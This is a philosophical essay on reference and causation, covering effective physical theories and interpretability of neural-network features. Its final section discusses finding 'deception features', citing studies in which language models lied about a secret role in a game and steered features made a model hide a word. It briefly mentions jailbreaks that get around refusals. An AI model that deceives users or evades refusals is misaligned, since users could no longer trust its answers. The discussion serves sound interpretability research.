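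Newton's law has an effective version too. The law becomes suspect at short distances, because the force it gives grows without limit as the distance $r$ shrinks to zero. The corrections are powers of $r_0/r$, for some short distance $r_0$. General relativity later gave $r_0$ as $2GM/c^2$, where $M$ is the mass of the attracting body, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. For the Earth, $r_0$ is about 9 millimetres, so $r_0/r$ at the surface is roughly one part in a billion. Rivat concludes that "gravity" in the effective law refers to a relation between massive bodies that are far apart, slow-moving and not too dense.

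### Why insensitivity to finer detail makes reference stable

So far, the method only shows which descriptions to distrust. A later theory might still overturn what physicists believe about gravity at large distances. Rivat argues that this is unlikely, because the effective law at those distances hardly depends on what happens at short ones.

Suppose someone discovers a radically new theory of gravity, and Newton's law turns out to be slightly inaccurate even at large distances. Physicists can make up the difference by adding more corrections and fitting their coefficients to the data. Deriving the law from a more complete theory, such as general relativity, gives corrections of the same form, so they seem to reflect the effects of finer physics rather than just rescue a refuted law. Because the corrections are powers of $r_0/r$, they shrink at large distances whatever the finer physics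 is, so the main description of gravity there should survive a wide variety of future theories.

The argument also applies to theories that contain no limiting scale of their own. Rutherford's description of the nucleus was the same whether he assumed a point or a ball of charge, and it did not depend on exactly how the nucleus interacted with the atom's electrons. Rivat's general rule is that we have good reason to expect a term to keep its referent if the referent falls within the theory's accurate range and its description would change little under many plausible accounts of what happens at larger or smaller scales.

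This is a reason for confidence but not a proof. Rivat conceded in 2020 that a future theory could be radically incompatible with an effective one even within the range where both predict correctly. The corrections might also miss some of the new physics that matters at large distances.

### The ether and phlogiston

Psillos held that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, but Rivat concludes that it referred to nothing. Maxwell's ether was supposed to consist of fine particles that pass light along by mechanical action. These properties concern very short distances, where the ether theories were inaccurate. Physicists at the time could not study such distances experimentally, so they already had no good reason to think that the term referred. They did have strong evidence from diffraction and interference that light behaves like a wave on larger scales, whichever kind of ether they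 believed in. They could therefore refer successfully to light waves, and in Rivat's view this explains why their theories worked so well.

The verdict depends on counting the mechanical structure as part of the core description, which Psillos did not do. Rivat's conditions cannot settle that dispute because he takes the choice of description as given. They do partly answer Stanford, who doubted that scientists can tell which parts of a current theory to trust. A physicist in 1880 could have known that nobody had tested the ether's fine structure, even though he could not have known that the ether would disappear from physics.

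Phlogiston is harder to fit in, because the theory's main mistake does not look like a mistake about scale. Chemists had clear evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance. Rivat thinks they could have successfully referred to a "principle of combustion" if they had meant an exchanged agent and left open whether the burning object emits or absorbs it. "Phlogiston" more specifically named something the object releases. Chemists commonly assumed that this substance was lighter than air to explain why metals gain weight when heated in air, but they had no independent way to test that. Supporters of oxygen later studied more substances, including sulphur and phosphorus, in closed vessels with limited amounts of air and water. If weight is conserved, a gain in weight means that something has entered the metal.

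Rivat describes emission as a "fine-grained" detail of the exchange, and defines the theory's range by the kinds, weights and volumes of the substances involved. This is a very loose use of "range", because whether a substance enters or leaves a piece of metal is a fact about the visible scale, and chemists could check it with a balance. The constraint gives the right answer for phlogiston, but so does the simpler observation that nothing fits the description.

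### Effective realism

Rivat is an effective realist. Scientific realists think that successful theories are at least roughly true of things we cannot observe, and effective realists apply this view to theories that are accurate only within a limited range. *Challenges to Effective Realism* (2019), a Virginia Tech thesis, points out that such theories are not simply true, so traditional realists can make little use of them.

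The debate began with quantum field theory, the framework for modern particle physics. Its predictions include some of the most accurate in science, but a straightforward calculation gives infinite probabilities. One remedy is to leave out everything above a chosen very high energy, called the cut-off. Many philosophers concluded that such a theory was not fit to describe the world. Porter Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that their method of interpretation misled them, and that the way physicists use these theories supports a more refined realism. James Fraser (2018) suggests that realists may be able to say which parts of current science will survive if they take one theory at a time. According to Rivat, the two stress different kinds of robustness. Williams relies on short-distance structure making little difference at longer distances. Fraser also looks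 for results that do not depend on which mathematical method physicists use to remove the infinities.

Rivat's proposal concerns only which things a theory's words can refer to. In *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, Ladyman and Lorenzetti go further and make existence itself relative to scale. On their view, mountains exist at the scale of everyday objects but not at the quantum scale. They hold that the things that exist at each scale are "real patterns", regularities that support predictions and describe the world more economically than a list of every detail. They regard even phlogiston theory as a partial success. Although phlogiston was not real, they think the theory captured real structure, because it correctly grouped burning, respiration and the calcination of metals (turning them to powder by heating) as one kind of process, with smelting as its reverse.

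### Ruetsche and Dougherty on separating the scales

Effective realists need reason to believe that what happens at high energies will not undermine their account of low energies. They usually rely on the renormalization group, a set of techniques for calculating how a theory changes as physicists lower the cut-off. In a large class of theories, nearly all possible interactions become negligible as the cut-off falls, so theories that differ greatly at high energies lead to almost the same physics at low energies.

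Laura Ruetsche (2018) argues in *Renormalization Group Realism* that this only makes the sceptical possibilities "retreat a level". The calculation compares theories within one space of theories, so a sceptic can accept the result and still doubt whether the next theory of physics will belong to that space. No calculation within the space can resolve that doubt. The same worry applies to the corrections to Newton's law, which cover only the possibilities physicists have thought to allow.

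In *A Problem of Scale* (2025), Ruetsche asks whether we may draw conclusions about the world from a mathematical step that physicists take for convenience. Interactions have coefficients in different units, so physicists multiply each coefficient by a power of the cut-off to turn it into a pure number. For one of the interactions that is supposed to fade, they multiply by the square of the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off by a factor of ten then makes this number a hundred times smaller, even if the original coefficient stays the same. This doubt applies less to the free-fall examples, because the ratios $z/z_0$ and $r_0/r$ compare two lengths, and we can check directly that gravity at 10 km differs little from gravity on the ground.

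She has also suggested that effective realism is hard to tell apart from empiricism. An empiricist can use a theory within its range, and talk as if its entities were real, without believing in them. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that a realist must also believe in an objective structure of laws and possibilities behind the phenomena. Rivat's account already goes beyond empiricism, since C\* requires an actual cause, which may be unobservable.

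Dougherty shows in *Effective and selective realisms* that physicists cannot always separate the scales by discarding high energies. His example is quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, whose predictions agree with experiment to about one part in ten billion. If we impose the most obvious cut-off on it, the probabilities of an experiment's possible outcomes no longer add up to one. Some failure of this kind is normal at high energies in an effective theory, but here it occurs at all energies, including those where the theory is supposed to be accurate, and it gets worse as we raise the cut-off.

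Dougherty presents this as a deliberately naive version of effective realism and considers two replies. The problem arises because different values of the electromagnetic potential, a quantity in the theory, describe the same physical situation. A conservative effective realist can say that a proper theory would have only one description for each situation, so the faulty cut-off could not be stated. But nobody has produced that theory yet, so for now this realist has no positive account of quantum electrodynamics. A radical effective realist keeps the potential, adds mathematical structure that records which values are equivalent, and applies the cut-off to that structure as well. The probabilities then behave properly within the theory's range. Dougherty prefers the second reply, although he admits that its account of how mathematics represents the world needs more work. His example also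 bears on Rivat's constraint, because a theory's range is a range of parameters, and in this case physicists get a usable range only if they first describe the system in the right way.

### Do Galileo's and Newton's descriptions still conflict?

Saatsi (2022), in *(In)effective realism?*, objects that realism about effective theories requires belief in too many things. He criticizes Matthias Egg's view that realists should believe in whatever an effective theory's explanations depend on. Saatsi argues that this view would commit realists to the light rays of geometrical optics and to the Coriolis force, which appears only because we describe the weather from a rotating planet.

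Egg's main example is Newton's gravitational force. He compares it to a virus, which fundamental physics does not mention either but which nobody considers unreal. Saatsi replies that viruses are consistent with fundamental physics, whereas Newton's force contradicts it. A Newtonian force makes things accelerate relative to an inertial frame, one in which a body with no forces acting on it moves at constant velocity. In general relativity, gravity resembles the push that passengers feel in a turning car and vanishes locally for anyone in free fall, so it cannot also be a Newtonian force.

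Ladyman and Lorenzetti answer that the two theories describe the world at different scales, so each kind of gravity can exist at its own scale. Saatsi has a good response. According to special relativity, no two distant events are simultaneous for everyone, although the disagreement is negligible for slow-moving observers. Careful physicists say that absolute simultaneity is unreal even at low speeds, and explain why assuming it there does no harm. Saatsi leaves open whether his objection also applies to Williams and Fraser, whose arguments depend on specific features of quantum field theory.

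The objection is a serious one for Rivat, because his account seems to imply that "heaviness" in Galileo's law and "gravitational force" in Newton's both refer. Galileo's term would refer to a quality inside each body, and Newton's to a relation between bodies. Rivat replies that each description is true or false only relative to its own range, so strictly speaking they do not contradict each other. He accepts that we can compare them where the ranges overlap. Close to the ground, $z$ is much smaller than $R_E$, and Newton's force per unit of mass becomes

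$$\frac{GM}{(R_E + z)^2} \approx \frac{GM}{R_E^2} = g$$

which is the same for every body. If we also leave the Earth out of the picture, as Galileo's law does, Rivat finds it plausible to reinterpret this quantity as a property of the falling body. He admits that philosophers still have to explain how a relation can become a property when we restrict the domain.

The numbers agree to within 0.3% up to 10 km, but close agreement does not make an inner quality the same thing as a relation to the Earth. On the Moon, a falling stone accelerates at about a sixth of the rate it does on Earth. If its heaviness were wholly internal, moving the stone there would not change it. Rivat can answer that the Moon lies outside the range of Galileo's law, and that nothing within the range would reveal the difference. This removes the contradiction, but "internal" then means much less, only that heaviness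 does not vary with anything that varies near the ground.

His treatment of Newton has the same drawback. The effective law, as Rivat interprets it, describes a relation between distant bodies and leaves open how gravity acts. It no longer conflicts with general relativity because it omits the action at a distance that caused the conflict. A defender of the ether could similarly propose that "ether" referred to whatever carries light waves over large distances, with the mechanical details left out. Rivat rejects this because he counts those details as part of what the ether was supposed to be. Tying descriptions to their ranges can therefore stop Galileo and Newton from contradicting each other, but only if we first decide how much of what each man believed belongs to the meaning of his term.

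## What it takes for an internal state to be a cause

Psillos, Hao and Rivat disagree about how much description a term needs, but all three require its referent to be a cause of something. Showing that a state inside Claude 3 Sonnet is a cause takes more than showing that it accompanies talk of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Causes and interventions

Barometer readings fall before storms, but turning a barometer's needle by hand does not bring on a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the lower reading and the storm. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses this case to connect causes with interventions. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if an intervention that changes $X$ would also change $Y$. The intervention does not have to be feasible, so the Moon's gravity can cause the tides even though nobody can change it.

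Not every way of changing $X$ counts. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they expect to, and then giving them the drug changes their health without the drug itself doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, from later work by Woodward and Hitchcock:

- The intervention alone determines the value of $X$.
- It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, as the patients' expectations do.
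- Nothing that affects $Y$ by another route causes the intervention. An experimenter who checked the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle would break this rule.
- It leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from those that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

These conditions refer to causes, so they cannot explain causation to someone who doesn't already understand it. They are still useful because an experimenter can check them without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$.

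Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can set activations exactly. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet when the target is a feature, because features interfere with each other when their directions are not at right angles. Adding one unit along one direction also adds half a unit along another that is 60 degrees away, so the second feature may cause a change in the output.

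Woodward's other main idea is that a causal relationship can hold over a limited range of changes. Take an equation for the height of a plant:

$$\text{height} = a_1 \times \text{fertilizer} + a_2 \times \text{water} + u$$

where $u$ covers everything else. If the equation is causal, an extra unit of fertilizer makes the plant taller by $a_1$. This may be true for modest amounts of fertilizer and water, but not for a truckload, and not for a plant heated to 1,000°C. Woodward calls a relationship invariant within a domain if it continues to hold under the interventions in that domain. Coulomb's law of electric force also fails at very short distances, so he sees only a difference of degree between it and the rule about plants. We can use either one to explain things inside its domain, even if we don't know where the domain ends.

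This is close to Rivat's idea of an accurate range, but Woodward requires more than correct predictions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" remains true whatever the weather, but it becomes false when someone adds a penny, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. Similarly, a label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature.

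### Information in a state and information in use

Researchers often study activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. They adopt three conditions for a state to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and it can misrepresent the thing. A probe provides evidence only for the first of these conditions.

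More observations of the same kind would not help, as an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows. Suppose a system has an input $X$, an internal state $Y = 2X$ and an output $Z$. In one version of the system $Z = X + 3Y$, and in another $Z = 7X$. The two versions have the same internal state and the same output for every input. But if the input is 1 and we set $Y$ to zero, the first version gives 1 and the second still gives 7, because only the first version uses $Y$.

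Researchers measure this difference as an indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define it as the value of some output measure $m$ on a normal run, minus its value when an intervention sets the internal state $z$ to an alternative value $z_2$:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z_1$ is the state's normal value, and "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. In the example, the indirect effect of $Y$ is 6 in the first version and 0 in the second. Training an SAE does not involve measuring indirect effects, so Mueller and colleagues class SAEs as correlational.

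### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions in three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with the example of a chat model refusing a harmful request.

At the level of association, researchers record the activations $h$ at some layer for prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. They then check whether $h$ predicts refusal, $y$, meaning that $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might represent something else, such as violent words, that affects both the activations and the decision.

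Researchers intervene by setting a layer's activations $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and comparing $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where $y$ is the model's output. If the model then refuses more often, intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

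The top level consists of counterfactual questions, which concern a single case. For example, if a particular jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? An average over many prompts cannot answer this. If a model refuses 50 out of 100 prompts and an intervention reverses every decision, the model still refuses 50, so the average effect is zero even though every outcome changed. Researchers also cannot infer much about other prompts from the answer for one prompt unless they have a model of the mechanism.

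Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only the activations, whereas a doctor cannot see how a treated patient would have done untreated. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this makes counterfactuals easy to obtain in neural networks. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as a claim about what the model would have done if it had not represented the request as harmful. To test that claim, researchers must already know which change to the activations alters this representation and nothing else.

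### Comparing a network with a simple model

A label usually implies that a state plays a particular role in the network's computation, which is a stronger claim than that it has some effect. We can write that role down as a simple causal model and compare the model with the network. If the two give the same results under matching interventions, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

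Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a causal model three parts: variables, equations that determine their values, and a set of allowed interventions. Comparing a detailed model $L$ with a simple one $H$ takes two maps. The first, $\tau$, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The second, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. For every allowed intervention $i$ on the detailed model, we need

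$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

where $L_i$ is the state that $L$ ends up in after the intervention $i$. We can intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result, or simplify the intervention and apply it to the simple model, and we must end up in the same place.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples is a vote with 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and two campaign advertisements. The detailed model contains every vote, while the simple one contains only the group totals and the winner. The allowed interventions are running and withholding the advertisements. Under these interventions, both models give the same chances for each result, because members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes is not allowed, because it does not set the group's total to a particular value.

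The allowed interventions make the range of a causal claim explicit. But leaving out the interventions on which a bad model fails could make it look good. Beckers and Halpern criticize an earlier definition for letting people choose $\omega$, the map between interventions, separately from $\tau$, the map between states, because this can hide important differences between the models. In their stricter versions, $\tau$ determines $\omega$.

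The map between states needs limits as well. A theorem by Sutter and colleagues, discussed in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), shows that if maps can be of any complexity, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even contrived maps as implementations in a minimal sense, because such maps would give someone control over the network. But they doubt that these maps explain much or help predict what the network does with new inputs.

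Researchers also have to choose values for their interventions. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, the source, and copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, the base. This guarantees that the network produces each copied value on some input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use such values to map the network's states to those of the simple model. If an input gives an internal state the value $z$, they map $z$ to the value that the corresponding part of the simple model takes on the same input. The map is undefined for values that no input produces.

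### A worked example: exclusive-or

A very small network can show what these tests establish. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each of which is 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two internal units:

$$h_1 = a + b \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a + b - 1) \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network computes exclusive-or, meaning that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on.

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | output |
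|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit $h_2$ is active only when both inputs are on, so "both on" is the obvious label. We might use a simple model of the network that adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on. To test this model, we copy $h_2$ from a run on (1,1) into a run on (1,0). The network now has $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$, so it outputs 1 − 2 = −1. When we make the matching change in the simple model, setting "both on" to true while the sum stays at 1, it also outputs −1.

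With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 ways to copy $h_2$, and the simple model correctly predicts the result of each. In ten cases, the copied value equals the old one, so nothing changes. In the other six, copying creates an internal state that no ordinary input produces, and the output is −2, −1 or 2. On ordinary inputs, $h_2$ is 1 exactly when $h_1$ is 2, so any change to $h_2$ alone breaks this pattern. Setting a barometer by hand can similarly combine a low reading with high pressure.

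Is it legitimate to learn about a network from states it never enters on its own? Some interventions do not even make sense. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume constant. The exclusive-or network has no such problem, since its arithmetic gives a definite output for any values of $h_1$ and $h_2$. But the result may depend on machinery that ordinary inputs never activate. Suppose we add a third unit:

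$$h_3 = \max(0,\; 2h_2 - h_1) \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2 + 10h_3$$

For all four ordinary inputs, $h_3$ is 0 and the network behaves as before. When we copy $h_2$ from (1,1) into (1,0), $h_3$ becomes 1 and the output is 9. The simple model still gives −1, so it fails the test even though it is right about every ordinary run. This is a serious failure if we want to know how the network would respond to steering, but we can ignore $h_3$ if we only want to know how it handles the four ordinary inputs. The simple model can fail in this way even when each copied value comes from a real run, because the combination of values can still be new.

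The label "both on" for $h_2$ fails if the original network's inputs can also take the value 2. On (2,0), $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0. The unit $h_2$ is still a cause, since setting it to 0 would change the output to 2. But $b$ is off, so an $h_2$ value of 1 would have to mean "both on" for (1,1) and "not both on" for (2,0). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that the abstraction does not hold when two inputs conflict in this way.

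A better description of $h_2$ is "the amount by which the total exceeds 1", which is correct for both the old and new inputs. The original 16 tests did not favour this description over "both on". Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about children who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation (both pairs matching, or both pairs different). If a child succeeds with shapes and faces but fails with arrows, they would conclude that the child's internal state stands at best for sameness within a limited domain.

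One could instead keep the label and say that on (2,0) the network misrepresents the inputs as both being on. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that talk of misrepresentation requires us to prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. That preference could be reasonable if the rest of the system treated the output for (2,0) as an error and tended to correct it. Nothing in the exclusive-or network does this, so the more accurate description seems preferable.

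### Approximate abstraction and averages

In practice, a simple model of a large network is never exactly right, so researchers measure how closely it matches the network. They can measure the worst-case error or the average error, and the two may be very different.

If each input can be 0, 1 or 2, there are nine possible inputs. The label "both on" correctly predicts whether $h_2$ is active on all of them except (2,0) and (0,2). The simple model, which adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are on, gives the right output only on the four original inputs. On (2,2), for instance, it outputs 2 and the network outputs −2. So a label can be fairly good at predicting when a state is active but much worse as part of an account of what the state does.

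If all nine inputs are equally common, the simple model is right 44% of the time. If the five inputs containing a 2 make up only 1% of the total, divided equally among them, it is right 99% of the time and its average error is 0.024. The worst error is 4 in both cases. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the input distribution, because the network and the simple model are unchanged.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern define several measures of this kind. The strictest uses the worst error over all inputs and all allowed interventions. Another averages over the inputs but still uses the worst intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe interchange intervention accuracy, a common measure in interpretability. It is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the simple model have the same output, so it averages over both inputs and interventions. A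 high score is good evidence about the kinds of input that went into the average, but the simple model can still fail completely on rare ones.

### Can a coarse state be a cause?

The value of a feature is a coarse fact about a network. Knowing that the Golden Gate Bridge feature has strength 5 does not determine thousands of other facts about the activations. The complete set of activations at a layer already determines everything the later layers do, so the feature may seem to have nothing left to cause.

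The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, the crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the example to argue that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should leave out details that make no difference.

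The exclusive-or network contains a similar case, which shows that the right level of detail depends on which effect we want to explain. Suppose we care only whether the output is above zero. If $h_2$ is 0, the output is above zero whether $h_1$ is 1 or 2, and if $h_2$ is 1, it is above zero for neither value. The difference between 1 and 2 therefore never matters to this effect, and the proportional cause is the coarser fact that at least one input is on. A purely logical model, "at least one on and not both", then passes all 16 tests too. If we care about the exact output, the difference does matter, and the exact value of $h_1$ is the better cause to cite.

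An intervention on a feature is supposed to leave the other causes of the output unchanged, but this condition makes sense only for causes that can vary independently of each other. The activations determine a feature's value, much as members' votes determine a group's total, so one changes the feature by changing some of the activations. The objection that this violates the condition mistakenly counts the activations as a further cause that competes with the feature.

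A more serious difficulty is that a coarse state may have no single effect. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, which would affect the people inside very differently from even heating. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern weight each detailed way of carrying out the intervention by its probability, so uneven heating counts for little if the heater has a fan that almost always warms the room evenly. Researchers who steer a feature need similar grounds for thinking that they change it in a way that is typical of ordinary runs.

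If these grounds exist, the coarse state is a cause in its own right. Rivat had to assume that nuclei exist as well as their protons and neutrons, but an interventionist needs only the weaker assumption that differences in the finer arrangement don't change the effect over the range in question. The range still matters, because if a trainer has tested the bird only with crimson and blue targets, nobody knows yet whether it is responding to red or to crimson.

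### Backup causes and other causes that tests miss

So far, a state has counted as a cause if changing it changes the output. But a state may also be a cause even if removing it changes nothing. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* describes a simple account that excludes such causes. On this account, an event C is a cause of E if both occur and E would not have occurred without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, and either rock would be enough to break it. The window would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so the simple account implies that neither rock was a cause.

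Woodward avoids such cases in his 1997 paper by discussing only general relationships, not single events. Interpretability researchers can't do the same, because they ablate particular components on particular inputs. Mueller argues that they will systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose that two neurons, $A_1$ and $A_2$, feed a third whose activation is $\min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, and that both have activation 1. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the third at 1, so neither seems to matter. Ablating both reduces it to 0.

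A backup cause, by contrast, acts only when another cause is missing. Suppose that one component adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, while a second does nothing as long as the first is active but adds 7 if it is missing. Ablating the first lowers the score by only 3, which makes it look less important than it is. Ablating the second alone has no effect. To find the backup, researchers must ablate it after removing the first. Mueller cites two published cases in language models, backup heads and the Hydra effect.

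It is less clear how often two causes are fully redundant at the same moment, as with the two rocks. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated such redundancy in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, so ablating any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Mueller's main remedy is to intervene in both directions, ablating a component when it is active and activating it when it is not. Turning on $A_1$ in a run where both neurons are at 0 raises the third from 0 to 1, which reveals the missing cause. Researchers can also ablate several components together, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With 300 active features, roughly the upper limit for a typical token in Claude 3 Sonnet, there are 44,850 pairs and about $10^{90}$ sets.

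More varied inputs also help tell causes apart. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make the name of a country more likely to come next. On a narrow set of questions, the two might be active together and look interchangeable. A passage about rivers or tax policy would distinguish them by activating only one.

Researchers can also overlook a cause if they measure only its effect on the model's output. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a state can affect the next layer of a network without any net effect on the output. Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had identified a feature in it that helps to continue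 sequences such as "1, 2, 3", but their circuit did not show what activates the feature. Mueller used the same method to look for causes of the feature's activation, rather than causes of the model's output. The resulting circuit led from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

A more permissive definition avoids many of these omissions. For Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, one variable directly depends on another if changing the second changes the first under at least one setting of all the other variables. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause, because it would have made the difference if Billy had not thrown. But the unit $h_3$ also counts as a cause of the output, although it is 0 for every ordinary input and has no effect on the output for any of them. Anyone who calls an internal state a cause therefore needs to specify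 for which inputs, and with what values of the network's other states.

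## What fixes the reference of a feature's name

Researchers can have good evidence that a state inside a network is a cause and still be unclear about which state their name for it refers to. "The deception feature" shows this difficulty better than "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" because people disagree about what deception is. Researchers particularly want to find a deception feature, since it might reveal when a model is misleading its users.

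### Three readings of "the deception feature"

Suppose researchers train an SAE on a language model and label entry 4,012 of its dictionary "deception". They could then use the phrase "the deception feature" in three ways:

- **As an index:** the phrase names entry 4,012, and the word "deception" only helps people remember which entry that is.
- **As a description:** it names whatever direction in the network fits the label, for instance by being active when the model deceives someone and inactive otherwise.
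- **As a role:** it names whatever internal state causes the model to deceive.

Used as an index, a name like "feature 4,012" always refers to an entry in the dictionary. But a dictionary trained on random numbers would also have an entry 4,012, so we can't learn anything about the language model from the fact that the name refers.

If a feature's name works as a description, it fails to refer to that feature when the label is wrong. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 language models play a game in which the other players demand to know the model's secret role. Every model gave a false answer at least once. The researchers then examined an existing set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Entries 14971 ("deception and betrayal") and 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), both labeled automatically, were inactive in most of the false answers. These results are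 preliminary, and the entries may respond to stories about deception instead. If so, "the deception feature", understood as the direction that is active when the model deceives, does not refer to entry 14971, even if a researcher has studied that entry under that name for months. It refers to another direction that fits the description, or to nothing if there is no such direction.

A correct label would not make the feature a cause either. A name that stands for a role refers successfully only if there is an internal cause, while other names can refer without one.

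Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, name features for their role in the model's behavior. They told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a word secret, and then asked for the word. They looked for features with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. They counted a feature as a deception feature if steering it made the model reveal a word it had been hiding, or hide one it had been revealing. They found 112 such features. Lowering the ten most common ones made the model reveal the word every time. Raising them made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been hiding it. So these features do not simply promote concealment. The scoring was also loose, since it counted any response without the secret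 word as deceptive, even a garbled one.

Whether the features play the role also depends on what deception is. Lim and colleagues define it as withholding information at a user's request. Williams and colleagues say the usual definition in philosophy is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. A model that openly refuses to reveal a password does not do that. The features might therefore be misleadingly named but still cause secrecy.

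Most labels come from the inputs that activate a feature, and these are a poor guide to its role. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that a feature's direction would make most likely if it fed straight into the model's final output stage. The input score is high if these tokens match the ones that activate the feature, and the output score is high if raising the feature makes them more likely. Few features scored high on both. One feature in an early layer responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Raising it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer had an input score of 0, yet raising it made the model write about hair. A feature with a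 low output score may still affect later layers in other ways, but the text that activates it would not show how.

Statistical scores can mislead in the same way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the measured effects of steering with the scores that researchers use to select features. For the highest-scoring features, the score was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

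### Several candidates for one name

Even a well-chosen role may fit more than one thing. This is the qua problem, which led Psillos and others to add descriptions to the causal theory of reference. It arises even for the word "feature". *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses the word for a row of the decoder, the direction $d_i$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for $f_i$, the number the encoder computes for each token.

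The encoder's number may also depend on something the network ignores. If every activation doubles, the dot product in the encoder doubles too. But language models contain normalization steps that rescale activations to a standard size, so the doubling does not affect later computations. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) concludes that ordinary SAEs waste entries on detecting a magnitude that the model does not use. The index of such an entry refers to something in the SAE, but the quantity the entry detects does not affect what the network does next.

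A feature's name could also refer to the earlier computation that produces the direction. Suppose a unit $e$ in an early layer sets the value of a direction $d$ in a middle layer, so that $d = e$, and the score of a false answer is $3d + 2e$. When $e$ is 1, the score is 5. Removing $d$ alone lowers it to 2, and removing $e$ lowers it to 0. Both are causes of the false answer, so the description "the state that causes the false answer" fits both. A description of the feature's role therefore needs to give a location as well as an effect, as in "the state in the middle layer that adds 3 to the score", which fits only $d$.

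The cause may also be a group of directions. Suppose two directions each add 4 to the score, and the model gives the false answer only if the score reaches 6. Removing either direction prevents the false answer, so each looks like *the* cause, although neither could produce the answer alone. The experiment by Lim and colleagues may contain a case like this. Lowering the features "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" together made the model reveal the word every time, while lowering other pairs from the top ten did so 46% of the time on average. The singular name "the deception feature" would then refer to at least two things.

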